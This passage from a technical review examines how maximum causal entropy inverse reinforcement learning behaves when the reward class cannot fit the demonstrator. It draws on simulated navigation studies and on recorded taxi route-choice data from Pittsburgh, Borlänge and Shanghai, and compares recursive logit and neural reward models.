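| Shehab and colleagues' own method | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Policy copied from the original grid | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| An earlier method with drifting weights | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Maximum entropy with constant weights | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The constant-weight learner received the demonstrator's exact policy, so sampling error does not explain its score. It predicted behaviour in the new grids less well than copying the old policy did. Villin and colleagues also found in simulations that a reward learned in one environment transferred worse than imitation, but their reward class was correct.

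The difference between the first row and each other row estimates a KL divergence from the true optimal policy. For the constant-weight learner, the difference is 0.074 in the grid with barriers and 0.106 in the sticky one. If these are averages per action, which seems likely given their size, they amount to about 3.7 and 5.3 nats over 50 steps. The learner fitted its reward in a different grid, so these figures don't measure the misfit in the projection theorem.

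Shehab and colleagues cite the 2008 method for this baseline, and wind sometimes blows the agent off course in their simulation. If they used the path model's values, some of the gap could also come from how that model handles random transitions.

### Information hidden from the learner

In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) removed information from a causal entropy learner's observations. The learner's reward was a neural network, so an overly simple reward formula was not the problem.

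In their navigation tasks, the demonstrator knows a hidden variable that determines which way to turn at a fork, while the learner sees only its position. The first task has a single fork. The second has two forks that depend on the same hidden variable, so the demonstrator turns left both times or right both times. In the third, a separate variable controls each of two forks. They also used a cancer simulator in which a doctor decides each month for 30 months whether to give chemotherapy, and they hid different measurements from the learner.

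Benac and colleagues fitted an ordinary reward, kept it fixed, and then looked for small adjustments to the reward on each trajectory that would make the recorded actions predictable. They proposed using the average size of these adjustments to measure how much information is missing.

| Task | Accuracy of ordinary reward | Accuracy with adjustments | Average size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
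| One fork | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Two forks, same hidden variable | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Two forks, separate hidden variables | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer, one tissue measurement hidden | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer, only time and two tissue measurements visible | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer, only time visible | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |

The navigation figures cover only decisions near the forks. Elsewhere, the ordinary reward predicted almost every action correctly. The adjustments for a trajectory come from the actions on that same trajectory, so the higher accuracy with adjustments does not measure how well they would predict unseen actions.

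In the cancer simulator, the ordinary learner's accuracy fell as the researchers hid more measurements. When only the time was visible, its errors clustered around months 3, 9 and 22. Accuracy here means predictive fit, so the experiment does not show how simulated patients would fare under the fitted policy.

The navigation results also show why low accuracy is a poor guide to misfit. Suppose that left and right are equally likely at each fork, and that the learner's position at the second fork does not reveal its first turn. When both forks share a hidden variable, the first turn predicts the second, but the fitted policy cannot use it. This is the earlier example of two turns that always agree, with a misfit of 0.69 nats. When the hidden variables are separate, nothing in the recordings predicts the second turn, so a policy that chooses each turn at random with equal probability fits the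 recorded behaviour perfectly, and the misfit is zero. The ordinary reward has nearly the same accuracy in both tasks, and the adjustments are larger in the task with no misfit. The adjustments measure information that would make the actions predictable, whether or not the recordings reflect it.

Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, removed features from the fitted reward. In their simulation, a designer chooses the insulation and airflow of a building with eight zones, and an operator then runs the heating and cooling. The designer uses causal entropy estimation to infer the operator's reward and predict how the operator will respond to changes in the design. The true reward included products of temperatures in different zones, but the fitted reward could use only the squares of individual variables.

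The restriction did not detectably change the designer's return, which was between −128.4 and −129.5, compared with −129.6 when the features were correct and −153.2 when the designer ignored the operator's response. Fixing three of the weights at 1, when their true values were 8, 3 and 8, also had almost no effect, giving a return of −129.9. Those three features varied least in the data, and the method already ignores directions in which the data contain little information.

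This result is encouraging for the designer's purpose, but the designer's return is a poor measure of fit. In another test, the operator reacted 5% to 35% less strongly than was optimal. The recovered reward's correlation with the true one was only 0.70 to 0.82, yet the designer's return improved to between −123.3 and −99.7, probably because the designer also pays for heating and cooling, and a less active operator uses less of both. Kusaka and colleagues do not report the fitted policy's return under the operator's own reward, where the missing products would matter.

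### Equal features and unequal returns

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) most directly tests whether a learner can match the demonstrator's features but get a lower return. The learner has access to only some of the features that determine the reward.

In the paper's simplest example, five cells in a row have rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. An agent starts in a random cell and must move left or right at each step. The optimal demonstrator goes right and then alternates between the last two cells. If the learner sees only visits to the middle cell, it cannot distinguish this policy from its mirror image, which goes left. Over ten time steps, the demonstrator earns 6.1 on average and the mirror image earns −6.1.

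An algorithm that only matches features could return either policy. The causal entropy limit treats left and right alike because its reward depends only on the middle cell, so it visits the two ends equally often and earns exactly 0. Maximising entropy avoids the worst outcome here, but the learner still earns none of the demonstrator's return, even though it matches the demonstrator's features perfectly.

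Haug and colleagues define teaching risk to measure how much true return the learner can lose this way. It is the largest value of w·v, where w is the true weight vector scaled to length 1 and v ranges over unit vectors along which the learner's features do not change. The teaching risk is 0 if the learner's features can express the true reward and 1 if they capture none of it, as in the five-cell example. If the learner's policy matches the demonstrator's on the learner's features in expectation, their true returns differ by at most the teaching risk times the distance between their full feature expectations. The bound assumes only this match, so it also covers the projection policy.

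The experiments used a 20-by-20 grid divided into 100 blocks, each with its own random reward. The learner saw between 1 and 100 random combinations of the block features and tried to match an optimal demonstrator. Its performance under the true reward varied widely when the teaching risk was high and became more consistent as the risk fell. Many learners with a fairly high teaching risk still did well, especially when future rewards were discounted only slightly, so that finding some distant source of reward was enough. The bound is therefore pessimistic for typical problems of this kind. Giving the learner the features that most reduced its teaching risk improved performance more than giving it random ones.

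The learner in these experiments used Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which does not maximise entropy. The results show how much returns can differ among policies with similar visible features, but not where the causal entropy limit falls in that range.

### Measuring the misfit directly

None of these studies reports D(P_E || P_∗) for a causal entropy learner in the environment where it was fitted. This divergence is easy to estimate in a simulation, because the researcher knows the probability that the demonstrator gives to each action. The researcher can simulate many of the demonstrator's trajectories, sum log π_E − log π_∗ along each, and average the sums. For the pursuers and the mechanic, this would have shown how much of the log loss came from the model and how much from the demonstrator's randomness.

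Kusaka and colleagues measured the total variation distance between the policies of the imperfect operator and a perfect one with the same reward. That distance can be large even when a different reward would fit the imperfect operator well. For instance, a higher weight on the cost of heating could explain much of a weak reaction.

The studies also report few statistics outside the features. Benac and colleagues come closest by showing where the learner's errors occur. A more informative experiment would report the variance of the return, how often two choices occur together, and how often the fitted policy does something that the demonstrator never does. It would also test the projection policy separately from the planner, because the guarantee on returns within the feature span applies only to the projection policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say that empirical work is needed to see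 how their results, which are entirely theoretical and include the formula for excess KL divergence, apply to practical problems.

### From simulated demonstrators to people

Every demonstrator in these experiments has a reward, and the researcher chose how its behaviour would depart from what the learner expects. Some demonstrators act at random a fixed share of the time, while others react too weakly or have preferences that drift. The experiments can show how each departure affects the fitted model, but not which departures are common in people or how large they are. Hong and colleagues' simulated people make more plausible mistakes, such as misjudging risks or neglecting the future, but each still follows one fixed rule.

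The loss also depends on the scale the researcher chooses for the reward. Doubling every reward in the five-cell example would double the loss without changing the misfit.

The researcher also knows exactly what the learner is missing. Shehab and colleagues could have given the constant-weight learner separate features for each time step, and Benac and colleagues could have revealed the hidden variable. Nobody has a complete list of the features that matter to a human driver, and a poor fit does not show which one to add. The driver may not even have a stable reward, in which case there is no true reward by which to score a fitted policy.

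## Evidence from recorded driving and route choice

With recorded trips, researchers can test how well a fitted model predicts new trips, but they have no true reward to compare with the fitted one. Studies of route choice usually treat turns as deterministic and take the starting point as given, so the difference between the path model and the causal model does not matter here.

### The Pittsburgh taxi drivers

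Ziebart and colleagues tested the 2008 method on 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS devices recorded over 100,000 miles of driving in 12 weeks. They matched the readings to the road network and split them into about 13,000 trips. After discarding roughly 30% as too short, too noisy or too cyclic, they trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the remaining 7,403 trips. The model used the same 22 weights for all drivers and destinations, one for each road or turn count.

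Each model received the start and end of a trip and had to predict the route between them.

| Model | Distance matched | Routes at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Cheapest route under action-based weights | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

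The action-based model scores each turn by the best route that follows it. The maximum entropy model did significantly better on every measure, but its lead in distance matched was only about one percentage point.

The first two measures use only the model's most likely route, so a model that gives that route a probability of 0.1 scores the same as one that gives it 0.9. The average log probability tests the model's whole distribution over routes. Its negative estimates the drivers' entropy plus the KL divergence from the drivers to the model. The drivers' entropy is the same for both models, so the difference of 1.06 estimates how much closer the maximum entropy model is to the drivers, in nats per trip if the logarithms are natural. The maximum entropy model typically gave the driver's actual route about 2.9 times the probability that the action-based model did.

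It is unclear whether these figures come from training trips or withheld ones. Ziebart and colleagues describe them in the text as log probabilities of training paths, but in the table's caption as those of withheld paths. This probably matters little, because with 22 weights and about 1,850 training trips, the average log probability should be higher on the training data than on withheld trips by only about 22/1,850, or 0.01 nats per trip.

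The choice of candidate routes could matter more. Ziebart and colleagues fitted the maximum entropy model over a fixed class of reasonably good paths, instead of all paths, to save time and reduce cycles. They do not say whether the action-based model had the same restriction, or how they scored trips outside the class. A model that spreads its probability over fewer paths can give each path a larger share, so part of the 1.06 may come from the restriction.

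The figures also don't determine the better model's own divergence, because the entropy-gap formula requires subtracting the drivers' entropy, and estimating that entropy would take many recorded trips between the same two points. If the drivers divided their trips between two given points evenly among 20 routes, their entropy would be 3.0 and the model's divergence 3.85. If they always took the same route, their entropy would be zero and the divergence 6.85.

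### What the 22 features left out

Comparing models can still give a lower bound on misfit. A model's divergence from the drivers' behavior cannot be negative, so if one model's expected loss is 0.1 nats higher than another's, its divergence is at least 0.1 nats.

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) provides such a comparison for the same taxi drivers. The drivers rated influences on their route choices from 1 to 5. Accidents averaged 4.50, construction 4.42 and time of day 4.31, and none of the 22 counts measures any of these. The new model added features for traffic reports, time of day and day of the week, and a separate feature for every road segment, with a penalty on large weights.

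This model matched 82.6% of the distance on withheld trips. The fastest-route model matched 72.5%, almost the same as before, so the test was probably about as hard. The new model was trained on about four times as many trips, but a model with 22 weights has little estimation error left after 1,850 trips, so the extra features probably account for most of the improvement.

Ziebart and colleagues also tested predictions of 55,725 individual turns. The average log probability was −0.240 without the traffic and time features and −0.201 with them. The model without these features was therefore at least about 0.039 nats per turn from the drivers' choices, even though it had a weight for every road. If these turns come from the 1,881 withheld trips that the paper uses for another test, the gap is at least about 1.2 nats per trip.

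These figures are almost certainly in natural logarithms. Random guessing had an accuracy of 46.4% and an average log probability of −0.781. A mix of 78% two-option decisions and 22% three-option decisions would give both numbers if the logarithms are natural. The 1.06 from the companion study is therefore probably in natural logarithms too.

Using one set of weights for all drivers may have added to the misfit, because a pooled model can represent variation in route preferences only as randomness. In a survey of 21 students about one familiar trip, no route was the favourite of more than 8, and 15 changed their choice with the time of day or the weather.

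### The same model in economics

Economists derive the same model from dynamic discrete choice, in which each action comes with a random bonus that the agent sees but the analyst does not, and the agent takes the action with the highest total value. If the bonuses are independent and follow the type I extreme value distribution, averaging over them gives the soft-optimal policy.

John Rust's nested fixed point algorithm, developed in the 1980s, finds the reward weights that maximise the likelihood of the recorded choices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) shows that for linear rewards the algorithm is equivalent to maximum causal entropy estimation, because both move the weights in the direction of the difference between the demonstrator's feature expectation and the model's. So when no reward fits, Rust's algorithm also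 converges to the pseudo-true weights.

Sanghvi and colleagues also analyse the conditional choice probability method, a faster method from economics. It calculates the value of future choices from an estimate of the demonstrator's policy, which avoids solving the soft Bellman recursion at every step. It has the same limit as maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning if some reward in the class fits the demonstrator, but the limits can differ if none does.

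The driver chooses between the long road and the old town, and never uses the old town's unlit lane. If the lane is always open, the full estimator fits a length weight of −0.693, because it calculates the old town's value as if the driver tossed a coin between its two streets. The faster method uses the driver's recorded choice of street and fits −1.386, which is the driver's own weight. Both methods predict the same route probabilities in this case. The nested pseudo-likelihood algorithm repeats the faster method's calculation with the fitted policy in place of the recorded one, which brings the weight back to −0.693 on the second round.

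In transport research, the model is called the recursive logit. Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom (2013), in *A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set*, describe a trip as a series of choices between road links. They show that this is equivalent to a multinomial logit over all possible paths, of which there are infinitely many because a driver could go round a loop any number of times. Each path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its utility.

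*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) reviews this literature and sets out the conditions under which the recursive logit, dynamic logit and maximum entropy models share one soft Bellman recursion. One condition is that loops carry a large enough penalty. Suppose two loops lead back to the same junction, each with a penalty of 0.5. Every extra circuit multiplies the total weight of the paths by 2 × exp(−0.5) ≈ 1.21, so the sum over all paths is infinite and the model does not exist at those reward weights. This cannot happen if the process stops after a fixed number of steps, as the projection theorem assumes, or if the analyst limits the class of paths.

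### Overlapping routes

Computer scientists and transport researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the network with three equally good routes, two of which share a road before they split. Ziebart and colleagues criticised the action-based model for giving the lone route half of the trips instead of a third. Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger (2015), in *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis*, would expect the lone route to get half, because the other two split just before the destination.

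The correct forecast depends on how the drivers choose. If they take the lone route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, a model with length as its only feature still converges to a probability of one third for each route, a misfit of 0.059 nats.

The difference matters more when the network changes. The recursive logit has a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning the ratio of two routes' probabilities depends only on the utilities of those two routes. If one of the overlapping routes closes, the model predicts that the probability of each remaining route rises from a third to a half. Drivers who regard the overlapping routes as nearly the same would switch to the one still open, so its probability would rise from a quarter to a half, while the lone route's would stay at a half.

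One remedy is to add a feature called link size, which corrects a route's utility for its overlap with other routes. This improves the forecast on the existing network, but independence of irrelevant alternatives still holds unless the analyst recalculates link size each time the network changes.

The nested recursive logit instead lets the temperature vary from road to road. If the temperature is μ on the shared road and 1 elsewhere, the odds of taking the shared road are 2 to the power μ. The lone route's share is a third at μ = 1, 41% at μ = 0.5, and close to half when μ is near zero. In another small network, Mai and colleagues removed the most popular of six routes. The shares of the two other routes that used its first road rose by 151%, while those of the remaining three rose by 93%. In the ordinary model, all five shares would have risen by the same proportion.

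They then tested both models on 1,832 car trips in Borlänge, Sweden, on a network of 7,459 links. The features were travel time, left turns, U-turns and the number of links. They split the trips at random 40 times, each time fitting the models to 80% and testing them on the rest.

| Model | Average held-out loss (nats per trip) |
|---|---|
| Recursive logit | 3.392 |
| Nested recursive logit | 3.336 |
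| Recursive logit with link size | 3.252 |
| Nested recursive logit with link size | 3.204 |

Letting the temperature vary reduced the loss by 0.056, while adding link size to the ordinary model reduced it by 0.140. One well-chosen feature therefore helped more than relaxing independence of irrelevant alternatives, even though the nested model already used link size to set its temperatures. The best model beat the ordinary recursive logit by about 0.19 nats per trip, so the ordinary model was at least about that far from the drivers' route choices. Little of this gap is estimation error, which should be roughly 0.001 nats with four weights and about 1,466 training trips.

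The weights also changed with the feature list. Adding link size to the ordinary model moved the weight on travel time from −2.49 to −3.06, with robust standard errors of about 0.10. The implied penalty for one extra link fell 30%, from 0.165 to 0.115 units of travel time.

The nested model forecasts better, but its fitted policy generally does not match the drivers' average travel time. With a single temperature, the prediction errors at successive junctions add up to the difference between the driver's features and the model's. When the temperature varies, the likelihood divides each error by the local temperature, so the sum no longer equals that difference. The guarantee of equal expected returns under linear rewards therefore no longer holds.

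*A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) handles overlap between routes by penalising a route according to the options at each junction along it. Fosgerau, Paulsen and Rasmussen model a traveller's choice as a flow across the whole network, with substitution between two routes depending on how much they overlap.

### Neural rewards in Shanghai

Most route choice models still use linear utilities, according to *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026). *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (Zhao and Liang, 2022) replaces the linear reward with a neural network that also depends on the destination, and trains it with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning.

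The data came from Shanghai taxis over six days in April 2015, in an area with 712 road links. The final set had 24,470 trips, all of which carried passengers, covered at least 15 links and used no link twice. Shorter trips were excluded because about 80% of them followed the shortest path. Each model was tested on a fifth of the trips at a time, after training on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 of the others.

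The neural model outperformed the recursive logit and every other model on all measures, although Zhao and Liang give most of the scores only in charts. With 10,000 training trips, its average edit distance was 0.228, meaning that about 23% of the links in a predicted route needed changing to match the closest recorded trip between the same points. Its score was 0.717 on BLEU, which measures shared sequences of links and gives 1 for a perfect match.

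This is good evidence that the neural model predicts better, but it does not isolate the effect of linear rewards, because the neural model also used extra features, such as the shortest remaining distance to the destination, and learned by trial and error. When Zhao and Liang removed the destination features, the edit distance rose to 0.829 because simulated trips got stuck in loops. The recursive logit does not need such features, since its recursion accounts for the destination.

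Another result points more directly to misfit. The recursive logit's scores on destinations absent from the training data barely changed between 100 and 10,000 training trips. If estimation error had been the main problem, the extra data should have improved them.

Zhao and Liang also found that, for the 50 drivers with the most trips, adding a learned description of each driver raised the average log probability of withheld trips from −4.206 to −3.869. The pooled model, which lacked these descriptions, therefore diverged from the drivers' behavior by at least about 0.34 nats per trip, even with a neural reward.

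*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports a 16–24% improvement in route quality worldwide, on a problem with hundreds of millions of states. Tran and colleagues caution that the evaluation is proprietary and that a platform selected the routes, so those routes may not reflect the population's preferences. *Incorporating graph neural network into route choice model* (2025) discusses neural corrections that let one option's utility depend on the others, which relaxes independence of irrelevant alternatives. In their August 2026 review, Tran and colleagues find good evidence for planning on large networks and for context-dependent rewards, but little for transfer between networks or for responses to real interventions.

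### Checking statistics outside the features

Average log probability can show that a model is missing something, but not what. To find out, an analyst can choose a statistic that is neither a feature nor a weighted sum of features, since feature matching makes the averages of those agree. One example is the share of trips that cross a particular bridge. The analyst then compares its value in the held-out trips with its value in trips simulated from the fitted policy between the same starting points and destinations.

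The size of the gap indicates how much the statistic would help as a new feature. Let δ be the gap, and let v be the variance of the statistic under the model after removing the part that the existing features predict. Adding the feature reduces the KL divergence by roughly δ²/(2v) when β = 1 and the gap is small. For the drivers who use the lone route half the time, the model predicts one third, so δ is 1/6 and v is 2/9. The estimated reduction is 0.063 nats, close to the true misfit of 0.059. A modest sample of 100 independent trips would reveal the gap, which would be about 3.3 standard errors.

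Testing each of Pittsburgh's 300,000 road segments at the 5% level would produce about 15,000 false alarms even if the model were perfect, so the analyst should choose a few statistics in advance or confirm any surprising results on fresh data.

The Pittsburgh and Borlänge studies did not include such comparisons. Their scores depend on more than the features but do not show which patterns the models failed to reproduce. Both datasets also exclude trips with loops, which may make the drivers' behavior look closer to the models' predictions than it is.

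Zhao and Liang came closer to testing the full forecast by comparing predicted and actual traffic on each link. Their neural model explained the most variation. But they predicted the traffic by simulating only five routes between each pair of points and rescaling the probabilities to add up to one, so the test was incomplete. Tran and colleagues also note that different sets of routes can produce identical link traffic.

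Zhao and Liang also compared how often each complete route occurred, which does depend on combinations of roads. Their neural model had a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.351 from the recorded frequencies, where zero would mean identical frequencies. This measure groups all predicted routes that are absent from the test data into one category, so it reflects how often the model predicts such routes but not what is wrong with them. For one pair of starting point and destination, they had 59 trips along 12 routes, enough for a rough estimate of the drivers' entropy. Such pairs may be rare, since the Borlänge data have 1,420 pairs for 1,832 trips.

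A road closure would test substitution directly. Zhao and Liang removed one link from their map and recalculated the predicted routes, but they had no recordings of what drivers did after a closure.
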